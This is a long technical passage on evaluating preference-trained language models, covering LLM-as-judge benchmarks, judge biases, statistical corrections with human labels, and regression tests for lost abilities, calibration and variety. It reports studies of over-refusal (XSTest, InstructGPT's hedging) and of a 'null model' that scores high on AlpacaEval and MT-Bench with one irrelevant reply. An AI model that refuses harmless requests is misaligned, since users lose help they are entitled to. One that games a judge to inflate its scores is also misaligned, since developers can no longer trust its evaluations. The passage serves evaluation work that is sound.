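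Researchers still use these benchmarks. *SP^2DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO, reports both raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies AlpacaEval's length regression to its own evaluation of personalized answers. Developers of open models have partly moved to newer tests. The Qwen team used Arena-Hard-Auto version 2 and IFEval to evaluate its July 2025 update to Qwen3, and Ai2's report on Olmo 3 later that year included AlpacaEval 2, IFEval and IFBench.

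The same benchmark name can refer to different measurements. The version of AlpacaEval in EvalScope, a public evaluation toolkit, still uses the November 2023 judge by default and doesn't support length control, according to EvalScope's *alpaca eval* page. Its win rates are not comparable with the official leaderboard's length-controlled win rates, even for the same answers. A report should name the judge, the baseline, the benchmark version and any correction for length or style.

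### Comparing checkpoints

Automated benchmarks are most useful for comparing checkpoints of one model. The evaluator should use the same judge, prompts and sampling settings for all of them. An outdated judge can still detect that a new checkpoint ignores instructions more often or writes clumsier answers, if it can recognize those faults. Using the same judge doesn't remove its bias toward long answers, however, so a checkpoint that has become wordier will benefit from it.

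The supervised reference model is usually the best baseline, as in human comparisons, and AlpacaEval's software lets developers supply its answers. The win rate then starts at 50%, where the benchmark is most sensitive. Developers who also want a length-controlled score should refit the regression, because AlpacaEval estimated instruction difficulty from comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo.

Evaluators who score two checkpoints against the same baseline should compare them instruction by instruction. If the differences between their scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard error of the mean difference over 805 instructions is 1.4 percentage points. Chance could then easily produce a lead of one point but would be unlikely to produce a lead of five.

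A gain on one of these benchmarks is less convincing if developers used that benchmark to choose among dozens of checkpoints, or if its judge also labeled the training data. Developers can choose a checkpoint with one benchmark, then test only that checkpoint on another benchmark with different prompts and a different judge.

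## How far can an LLM judge stand in for people?

Automated benchmarks are useful only if the judge's verdicts match those people would give. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested this for GPT-4 in 2023. Six models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers. Each person judged answers to at least 20 questions, which produced about 3,000 votes in total.

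As in MT-Bench's pairwise scoring, a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The researchers defined agreement as the chance that two judges, such as GPT-4 and a person or two different people, give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first turn:

| Judges compared | Ties included | Ties left out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
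| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The 85% figure leaves out ties, so it covers only 859 of the 1,343 comparisons behind the 66% figure. Leaving out ties makes inconsistent judges look better, because a verdict that changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order counts as a tie and is dropped. On about 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-3.5 agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4 did when ties were left out (83% and 87%), but much less often when they were included (54% and 64%).

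GPT-4 agreed with people slightly more often than people agreed with one another, but this doesn't make it a better judge than a person. By the calculation used for the noise ceiling, if people agree with one another 81% of the time, a judge that always picked the majority's answer would match any one person's vote between 81% and 89% of the time. GPT-4's agreement rate was in the middle of that range.

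### Newer judges

Agreement with the MT-Bench voters has hardly changed since. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges, including several released in early 2026, and found agreement between 79% and 85% without ties. They also used JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. There the judges' accuracy ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. The table shows six of them, in percent:

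| Judge | Agreement with people, MT-Bench | Accuracy, JudgeBench | Verdicts that changed with the order, MT-Bench → JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9 | 96.4 | 3.5 → 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8 | 95.6 | 3.8 → 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6 | 81.2 | 11.4 → 10.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | 82.5 | 80.4 | 12.2 → 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 84.1 | 66.4 | 7.7 → 25.3 |
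| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0 | 64.5 | 18.9 → 36.7 |

Llama 3.3 70B matched people's preferences about as often as the two best judges, but it was right on only two-thirds of the pairs with a correct answer, when guessing would get half right. A developer who validated a judge only on preferences would have missed this weakness. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so models such as GPT-5.4 might do better in normal use.

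They also report much lower Cohen's kappa values on MT-Bench, between 0.38 and 0.51, and conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates a judge's ability. Ties probably explain part of this gap. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of a third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. A kappa of 0.48 corresponds to about 65% agreement, close to GPT-4's 2023 figure with ties included.

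A judge with high average accuracy can still do poorly on difficult cases. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges classified answers by accuracy and were right about 96% of the time overall, but only 60% to 70% of the time on ambiguous items. Adding long examples to the prompt raised accuracy on those items from 61.8% to 66.3%.

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 graded math answers much more accurately when it had a reference solution. Without one, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 tests. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to six, and giving it a solution it had written separately reduced it to three. The wrong answers had apparently misled it on problems it could solve alone.

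### Ranking models and comparing checkpoints

A judge can rank a varied group of models almost perfectly and still choose the wrong one of two checkpoints. Suppose people and a judge give nine models these win rates, in percent, against the same baseline:

| | A | B | C | D | New checkpoint | Old checkpoint | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 52 | 50 | 40 | 25 | 10 |
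| Judge | 93 | 84 | 71 | 63 | 51 | 54 | 38 | 22 | 8 |

The judge is never off by more than four points, and its rank correlation with people is 0.98. But it wrongly ranks the old checkpoint above the new one, the only comparison the developer cares about. The MT-Bench study found that closely matched models are also harder to judge in practice. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time when one model was far better, but only about 70% when the two were close.

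High agreement doesn't rule out a large bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge with 85% agreement can overstate or understate a win rate by up to 15 points. In the worst case, it could reverse the order of two models whose true win rates differ by almost 30 points. The ranking would survive if the bias were the same for every model, but agreement figures don't show whether it is.

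The ranking is especially unreliable when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge grades 100 yes-or-no questions against its own answers, of which 80 are right. Checkpoint A gets the same 80 right and five more, and checkpoint B gets the same 80 right and ten more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and accepts the mistakes it shares with each checkpoint, so it gives A 95% and B 90%, though their true scores are 85% and 90%. In a less extreme test, Dorner and colleagues graded ten leading models on the knowledge test MMLU against the answers of Llama 3 70B. Those answers were 79% accurate, but the ranking they produced was far from the correct order.

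### Position and length

To test for position bias, evaluators show the judge the same two answers in both orders. The MT-Bench researchers did this with pairs of similar answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude v1. The newer judges in the table above changed their verdicts less often, but the answers they compared were also easier to tell apart.

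Repeating a comparison with the answers in the same order won't reveal position bias. Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 (1 is perfect), but Norman and colleagues found that it favored one position 69% of the time. Judging each pair in both orders and counting changed verdicts as ties removes the advantage of a position, but a judge whose verdict changes on a third of pairs then provides no information about those pairs. Evaluators with many prompts can instead randomize the order, which requires half as many judgments.

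Length bias is harder to isolate because longer answers are sometimes better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* tested for it by taking 23 answers that contained a numbered list and adding a reworded copy of the list, which made the answers longer without adding information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

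Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and they suggest that length bias has become a minor practical concern. This evidence is weaker than the padding test because they didn't hold quality constant. If the longer answers in a test set are sometimes padded and sometimes more thorough, a judge could make mistakes in both directions and still show no correlation. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests for 12 biases, including length, and finds that even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several.

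Length control doesn't change individual verdicts. To improve those, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) proposes adding a warning about the bias to the judge's prompt, or having the judge check its first verdict for bias and then reconsider. Reconsidering could also change a correct verdict, so evaluators should first test both methods on pairs with known answers.

### Favoring related models

A judge may prefer answers it wrote, or answers from a model trained on its output. The simplest test compares the win rates a judge gives with the win rates people give. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and for Claude v1 the gap was about 25 points. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. The researchers couldn't establish self-preference, partly because the data was limited and partly because GPT-4 and Claude v1 also favored some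 other models.

A judge may also favor its own answers because they are better, or because it overlooks the same mistake when writing and when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) includes a check that replaces the judge with an unrelated one. If the new judge favors the same answers just as much, self-preference is unlikely to be the cause.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) studies cases where one language model writes the training data for another and a related model then judges the trained model. Its score measures how much a judge favors models trained on data written by the judge itself or by a related model.

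| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer inherited from the judge through training | 19.3% |
| Different models in the same series | 8.9% |
| Different series | 2.8% |

Evaluators can reduce this bias by choosing a judge from another series. Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined a set of errors made by a separate grading model. Three LLM judges repeated its wrong answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with an expected 10 if their mistakes had been independent. The three judges' combined verdict never beat the most accurate single judge, though the comparison somewhat favored that judge because the researchers identified it from the same data.

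### Preferences that form a circle

A judge's choices are intransitive if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Evaluators can test for this by having the judge compare all three pairs among three answers to the same prompt, then counting how often its choices are intransitive. A judge that chose at random would be intransitive a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of choices are. The agreement studies above don't report this rate.

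Circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter because most benchmarks compare models with a fixed baseline. If each of those wins happens 60% of the time, C looks better than B when A is the baseline, even though B beats C directly. A Bradley-Terry fit with equal numbers of each comparison would give all three the same rating. This is another reason to compare two checkpoints directly. Developers with many models can use several baselines and check whether the ranking changes. Grading each answer separately prevents circles because scores always have an order, but it often produces ties.

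### A reply that ignores the question

Agreement studies use ordinary answers, so they can't show how a judge handles answers designed to fool it. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. The null model got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 originally scored 8.99.

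A developer is unlikely to produce such a reply by accident, and anyone who read a few answers would notice it. But the researchers warn that a cheater could use a language model to write less obvious replies. Their result also means that correcting for length doesn't make a benchmark secure. Developers should read a sample of winning answers, especially after a sudden jump in score.

### When the judge also supplied the reward

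Developers use LLM judges in training as well as evaluation. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists reward modeling and filtering synthetic data among their uses. Lai and colleagues, for example, trained policies with judges that wrote out their reasons. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, the score is just the proxy reward on new prompts.

Using a relative of the training judge only partly solves this. Suppose the training judge's score is the sum of three independent parts: true quality, with a variance of 1, errors that it shares with a related judge, with a variance of 0.5, and errors of its own, also with a variance of 0.5. If all three are normally distributed, choosing answers that this judge scores 2 points above average gives the following results:

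| Judge used for evaluation | Apparent gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|
| The judge that supplied the reward | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Its relative | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A judge with unrelated errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The same problem arises in DPO if a judge labeled the preference pairs, because the policy learns the judge's preferences from them. Comparing two checkpoints doesn't remove the problem, since the one trained longer has had more opportunity to learn those preferences. Developers should report which models supplied the reward, labels and example answers, and evaluate with a judge unrelated to any of them. Developers also need human labels, because unrelated judges can still share errors.

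### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small human-labeled sample can reveal how often a judge is wrong. Suppose people's votes define which answer really won, and that there are no ties. The sample shows that the judge recognizes 80% of the policy's true wins and 70% of its true losses. It therefore records the other 30% of true losses as wins. If w is the policy's true win rate, the judge will report

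observed win rate = 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w)

If the judge reports 56%, then 0.56 = 0.3 + 0.5w, so the true win rate is 52%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula:

true win rate = (observed win rate + share of losses recognized − 1) / (share of wins recognized + share of losses recognized − 1)

This judge's errors distort some win rates more than others:

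| True win rate | 40% | 50% | 52% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed win rate | 50% | 55% | 56% | 60% | 65% |

An observed win rate of 54% corresponds to a true rate of 48%, so what looks like a small lead is a loss. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to adjust a test's threshold instead of the score. With this judge, a policy would have to win more than 55% of the observed comparisons before a developer could claim that people prefer it.

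Lee and colleagues tried the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six models, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six. Correcting them with error rates estimated from a tenth of the human votes brought the average bias close to zero, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

The correction also needs the right error rates for each model. Suppose two checkpoints both have a true win rate of 52%, but the judge favors the new one's style and recognizes only 65% of its losses. The new checkpoint's observed win rate is then 58.4%. Correcting it with the old checkpoint's error rates gives 57%, a false gain of five points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing error rates between models without justification, because even a modest remaining bias can reverse the result when two models are nearly tied. *Robust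 LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method that can use different error rates for different kinds of output.

Correcting an LLM judge's bias can be worthwhile when there are many models to rank. In an experiment in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), a method with a budget of 120 comparisons found 50% of the top models without bias correction and 61% with it. Choosing more informative comparisons raised the share to 82% with correction, but only to 51% without it.

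### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, measures the judge's average error directly:

estimate = judge's win rate on all prompts + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the labeled prompts

Suppose the judge gives the policy a win rate of 56% on 10,000 unlabeled prompts. On another 200 prompts, people give the policy 53% and the judge gives it 57%. The judge's figure is four points too high on those 200, so the corrected estimate of the human win rate on the 10,000 is 52%.

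The labeled prompts must be a random sample from the same evaluation. Suppose a developer reused labels from an easier comparison, in which the policy's true win rate was 70%. The judge would report 65% there, as in the table above, and seem five points too strict. Adding those five points back would give an estimate of 61% instead of 52%. Lee and colleagues point out that their formula avoids this error, provided that the judge's accuracy on wins and its accuracy on losses are each the same in both sets.

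With a weak judge, neither method is sure to beat simply counting the human votes. Dorner and colleagues describe a third option, which takes a weighted average of the prediction-powered estimate and the human win rate on the labeled prompts. With the best weight, it has no more variance than human labels alone. These are the approximate 95% margins for the judge that recognizes 80% of wins and 70% of losses, with 200 human labels and 10,000 judge verdicts:

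| Method | Margin |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.9 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | ±12 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±6.9 points |
| Weighted average, with about half the weight on each estimate | ±6.0 points |

Correcting with estimated error rates does worst because dividing by 0.5 doubles every sampling error. Lee and colleagues' analysis implies that a judge equally good at recognizing wins and losses must get more than about 85% of each right before this method can beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, which is an easier task.

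### How many human labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues prove a limit that applies however many verdicts the judge supplies. For any unbiased method that labels a random sample, each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. For the judge in the example, ρ² is about 0.25, so 200 labels are worth at most 268. For two evenly matched models and a judge that recognizes wins and losses equally well, ρ is twice the agreement rate minus one:

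| Agreement with people | Most that one label can be worth |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1.2 labels |
| 80% | 1.6 labels |
| 85% | 2.0 labels |
| 90% | 2.8 labels |
| 95% | 5.3 labels |

Disagreement among people also limits how many human labels a judge can save. If two people agree 81% of the time, even a judge that always picked the majority's answer would match at most about 89% of individual votes, so each human label combined with the judge would be worth at most about 2.6 human labels alone. The saving would be much smaller for closely matched checkpoints, where GPT-4's agreement with people fell to about 70%.

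The paper's best-known result is that a judge can at most double the effective number of true labels when it agrees with those labels no more often than the evaluated model gets a correct or winning score. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge grades 10% or more of them wrongly, the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model. A policy that wins 52% of comparisons doesn't meet this condition if the judge's agreement is 75%, but the general formula still limits the judge's benefit to the equivalent of a third more labels.

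In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, an LLM judge could cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by less than half, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final choices increased the saving somewhat. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized judge.

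## What damage do preference scores miss?

A model can win comparisons while losing abilities that the prompts don't require. When Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's PPO training, its score on a reading-comprehension test rose by 18 points, but labelers liked the versions trained with and without that text about equally. Reading comprehension had little influence on the votes because about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming and only about 18% were for classification or question answering.

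Preference scores can miss damage that doesn't show in any single answer. A rater who reads one story can't tell whether the model would write nearly the same story next time. The scores can also miss damage that affects too few prompts to change the average much. If a policy wins 70% of comparisons and then starts refusing 2% of requests that it should answer, its win rate falls only to 68.6%, a change that most human evaluations are too small to detect.

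### Lower scores on standard tests

Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3, the supervised model and both PPO versions on the same public datasets. These are some of the scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, out of 100:

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2 (reading), with examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic), with examples | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
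| DROP, without examples | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French-to-English translation, with examples | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation), with examples | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

To reduce the alignment tax, the researchers added a term to the training objective:

γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

This rewards the policy for continuing to predict the kind of text GPT-3 first learned from. A γ of 27.8 worked well for all three model sizes. With examples in the prompt, it recovered all of the loss on SQuAD and 10 of the 13 points lost on translation. The researchers also tried raising the KL coefficient to 2.0, 100 times its default, on their smallest model. Reward fell sharply, and the reading scores still didn't fully recover.

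Preference training did not lower every score. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 and the PPO model both classified the sentiment of film reviews with 94.4% accuracy. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 25% to 75%.

### Which stage caused the loss?

Comparing GPT-3 with the PPO model combines the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training. Evaluators can separate them by testing all three models on the same items:

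supervised stage's loss = base model's score − supervised model's score

preference stage's loss = supervised model's score − policy's score

On SQuAD with examples, the model lost 3.9 points in the supervised stage and 14.0 in the preference stage. On HellaSwag, it lost 5.0 points in the supervised stage and regained 1.8 in the preference stage.

The DROP results depend on whether the prompt includes examples. Without examples, the supervised stage accounts for 11.7 of the 14.5 points lost. With examples, the supervised model did as well as GPT-3, so it still had the ability but needed to see what kind of answer was expected. Even with examples, the PPO model scored 8.1 points lower than the supervised model. Evaluators should therefore test each model with and without examples before concluding that it has lost an ability.

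InstructGPT's figures show only approximately how much of the damage came from PPO, because PPO didn't start from the supervised model in the table. That model had trained for 16 passes over the contractors' example answers. PPO started from a model that had trained for two passes, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. Developers should keep and test the exact checkpoint from which preference training begins.

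### Does KL predict forgetting?

Nobody can test every ability a model had before training, so an early warning of forgetting would be useful. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes predicting forgetting from the KL divergence between the starting and trained models, measured only on prompts from the new task.

Researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO without a KL penalty). They tried dozens of training settings and tested the resulting models on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with reinforcement learning lost less performance on the unrelated benchmarks.

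This happens because a task can have many solutions, some much closer to the starting model than others. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers tends to eliminate C and keep A and B in proportion, at 75% and 25%. The trained model's KL divergence from the starting model is 0.22 nats. Supervised training on examples that all give B also reaches perfect accuracy, but with a KL of 1.61 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully correct policy with the lowest KL from the starting model.

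They checked this explanation on a small image classifier, where they could calculate the closest solution exactly. Supervised training on labels drawn from that solution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Forgetting therefore depends on the distribution the model ends up with, not the algorithm that produced it. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this task, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained 34% to 58%.

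For the language models, KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but its correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52 across models, methods and datasets. That explains about 27% of the variation, and in some cases a model with higher KL had forgotten less than one with lower KL.

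The result may not apply to preference training. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, whereas a reward model can also reward mistakes. They also measured forward KL, while PPO usually penalizes reverse KL. Reverse KL was a slightly weaker predictor for the image classifier (93%). High KL is a good reason to run more tests, which are still worth running when KL is low.

### Overconfident answers

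On a multiple-choice question, a model's confidence is the probability it gives to the option it chooses. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 plots confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU. The expected calibration error was 0.7 percentage points for the pretrained model and 7.4 for the post-trained model.

The formula for the optimal policy suggests one reason. For example, the reference model might give its preferred option a probability of 70% on a group of two-option questions and be right 70% of the time. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the preferred option earns 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the preferred option by e^4, or about 55. This raises the option's probability to 99%, but it is still correct only 70% of the time.

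This kind of damage is largely reversible. Raising the temperature to about 5.7 when calculating confidence would bring it back to 70%. On questions where the reference model had been 90% sure, the same temperature would give 86%. Developers need questions with known answers to find the right temperature. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pretrained model to help recalibrate the finished one. It also plots calibration for Llama 3.1 8B before and after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. This comparison is more useful than GPT-4's because it separates the methods.

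Supervised fine-tuning can also make a model more certain. Ouyang and colleagues gave models pairs of sentences that differed only in whether, for example, a mechanic was "he" or "she". Neither version is more correct, so an unbiased model would find them equally likely, with an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy was 0.74 bits for GPT-3, 0.50 for the supervised model and 0.62 for the PPO model. When PPO training also included pretraining text, the average returned to 0.74.

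Calibration also varies widely between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on questions from the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4's confidence averaged 96%, it was right 93% of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time. These figures don't show how preference training affected either model's calibration, because they don't compare the same model before and after that training.

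### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the effects of RLHF on LLM generalisation and diversity*, found that models trained with RLHF performed better than supervised models on prompts unlike their training data, but gave less varied answers.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced this loss through the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from Ai2. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Olmo 3 Think first learned from reasoning written by two other models, and Olmo 3 Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity:

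| | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

DPO is the only one of these stages that used preference pairs, and in both models it removed less diversity than supervised fine-tuning did. It removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think, because Instruct had more left when DPO began. The two rows are not independent, though, because Instruct's supervised stage started from the supervised Think model.

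Preference comparisons can hide a loss of variety in creative writing. An LLM judge preferred each finished model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the base model had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, while 16 from either finished model had only as much as about 2.6. Think's vocabulary became more varied as its stories grew more alike, so counting distinct words or phrases would have suggested that variety had increased.

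The loss can also change which model scores higher. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, Think solved 87.7% on the first attempt and Instruct solved 81.2%. With 16 attempts at each problem, Instruct solved 98.2% and Think solved 95.7%.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, and losing those is not damage. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on IFEval, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval.

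Different models may also give similar answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". It also found that most pairs of answers to the same prompt had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different prompts.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is too easy to beat because any two answers to the same prompt share a topic. They found that even answers with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. The original study's figure was 61%, so some excess similarity remains. They also relabeled answers from 43 of the original study's models and found a river in 90% of them and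 weaving in only 3%, so the answers were highly concentrated, but not in two clusters. Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be, and "time is a river" is a very old metaphor. The comparisons also don't show whether preference training made the models more alike.

Prompting can restore some variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't test whether the answers were as good. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that developers can't solve the problem at inference time alone, but the only inference-time remedy they tested was turning off the model's reasoning.

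### Needless refusals

A policy trained to decline dangerous requests may also decline harmless ones that sound similar. *XSTest* (2023) tests for this with 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten categories, and 200 unsafe prompts made by changing safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person".

Evaluators need the refusal rates on both safe and unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything gets a perfect score on the safe ones. Suppose training raises refusals from 80% to 95% on the unsafe prompts and from 4% to 12% on the safe ones. An evaluator who tested only the unsafe prompts would see an improvement and miss the rise in refusals on safe prompts, which shows that the policy has partly learned to react to alarming words. The 12% is not an estimate of how often the model would refuse users, because the researchers wrote the safe prompts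 to provoke this mistake.

Instructions can also make a model decline more often without further training. On TruthfulQA, Ouyang and colleagues told models to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. For the largest PPO model, the instruction raised the share of true answers from 76% to 94% but lowered the share of answers that were both true and informative from 75% to 59%. Evaluators should therefore test refusals with and without the system prompt to see whether the prompt or the training causes them.

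Evaluators should also count answers that avoid the question without refusing to answer. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model learned to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility.

### A compact regression suite

Developers can check for all four losses with a small set of automated tests. They should run the whole set on the base model, the supervised model and the policy. The tolerances below are example limits on how much worse the policy can perform than the supervised model.

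| Possible loss | Test | Example tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | About 2,000 items for each ability users need, with and without examples | 2 points on each |
| Calibration | Confidence on multiple-choice questions, before and after adjusting the temperature | 3-point rise in calibration error |
| Variety | 16 answers to each of 200 open-ended prompts, plus correct answers to checkable ones | 20% fall in average difference in meaning |
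| Needless refusals | XSTest's safe prompts, with its unsafe prompts as a check | 4-point rise on the safe prompts |

Developers should set the tolerances before anyone sees the policy's scores. Otherwise they may be tempted to dismiss whatever the policy lost as unimportant. The written plan should also specify the prompts, sampling settings and scoring method, because the DROP results show how much changing the prompt can affect the outcome.

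A tolerance should reflect how much loss users would accept, but the test must also be large enough to check it. For tests scored right or wrong, the number of items needed is about

n = 7.84 × d / t²

Here t is the tolerance and d is the share of items that only one of the two models gets right. With this many items, the test has an 80% chance of showing that a policy's loss is below t if the policy has lost nothing. If d is 10% and t is 2 points, the test needs 1,960 items. XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, so if d is 5%, the smallest practical tolerance is about 4 points.

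The policy should pass only if the entire 95% interval for its loss is below the tolerance. Finding no significant decline is not enough, because with 100 items and d at 10%, the margin of error is about 6 points, so a real loss of 5 points would often go undetected.

Running more tests makes a harmless policy more likely to fail at least one. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests, it has only an 11% chance of passing them all. Doubling the number of items in each test raises the chance of passing all ten to about 79%. Developers can also agree in advance to repeat a failed test once on new items.

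When developers train a model in several rounds, they should compare each round with the original supervised checkpoint. If they compare each round only with the previous one, five rounds that each lose 1.5 points could all pass a 2-point limit, even though the model has lost 7.5 points in total. The plan should also state what happens after a failure. If only calibration fails, adjusting the temperature may be enough. If reading scores fall, developers could mix in pretraining text or return to an earlier checkpoint, then rerun the whole suite.
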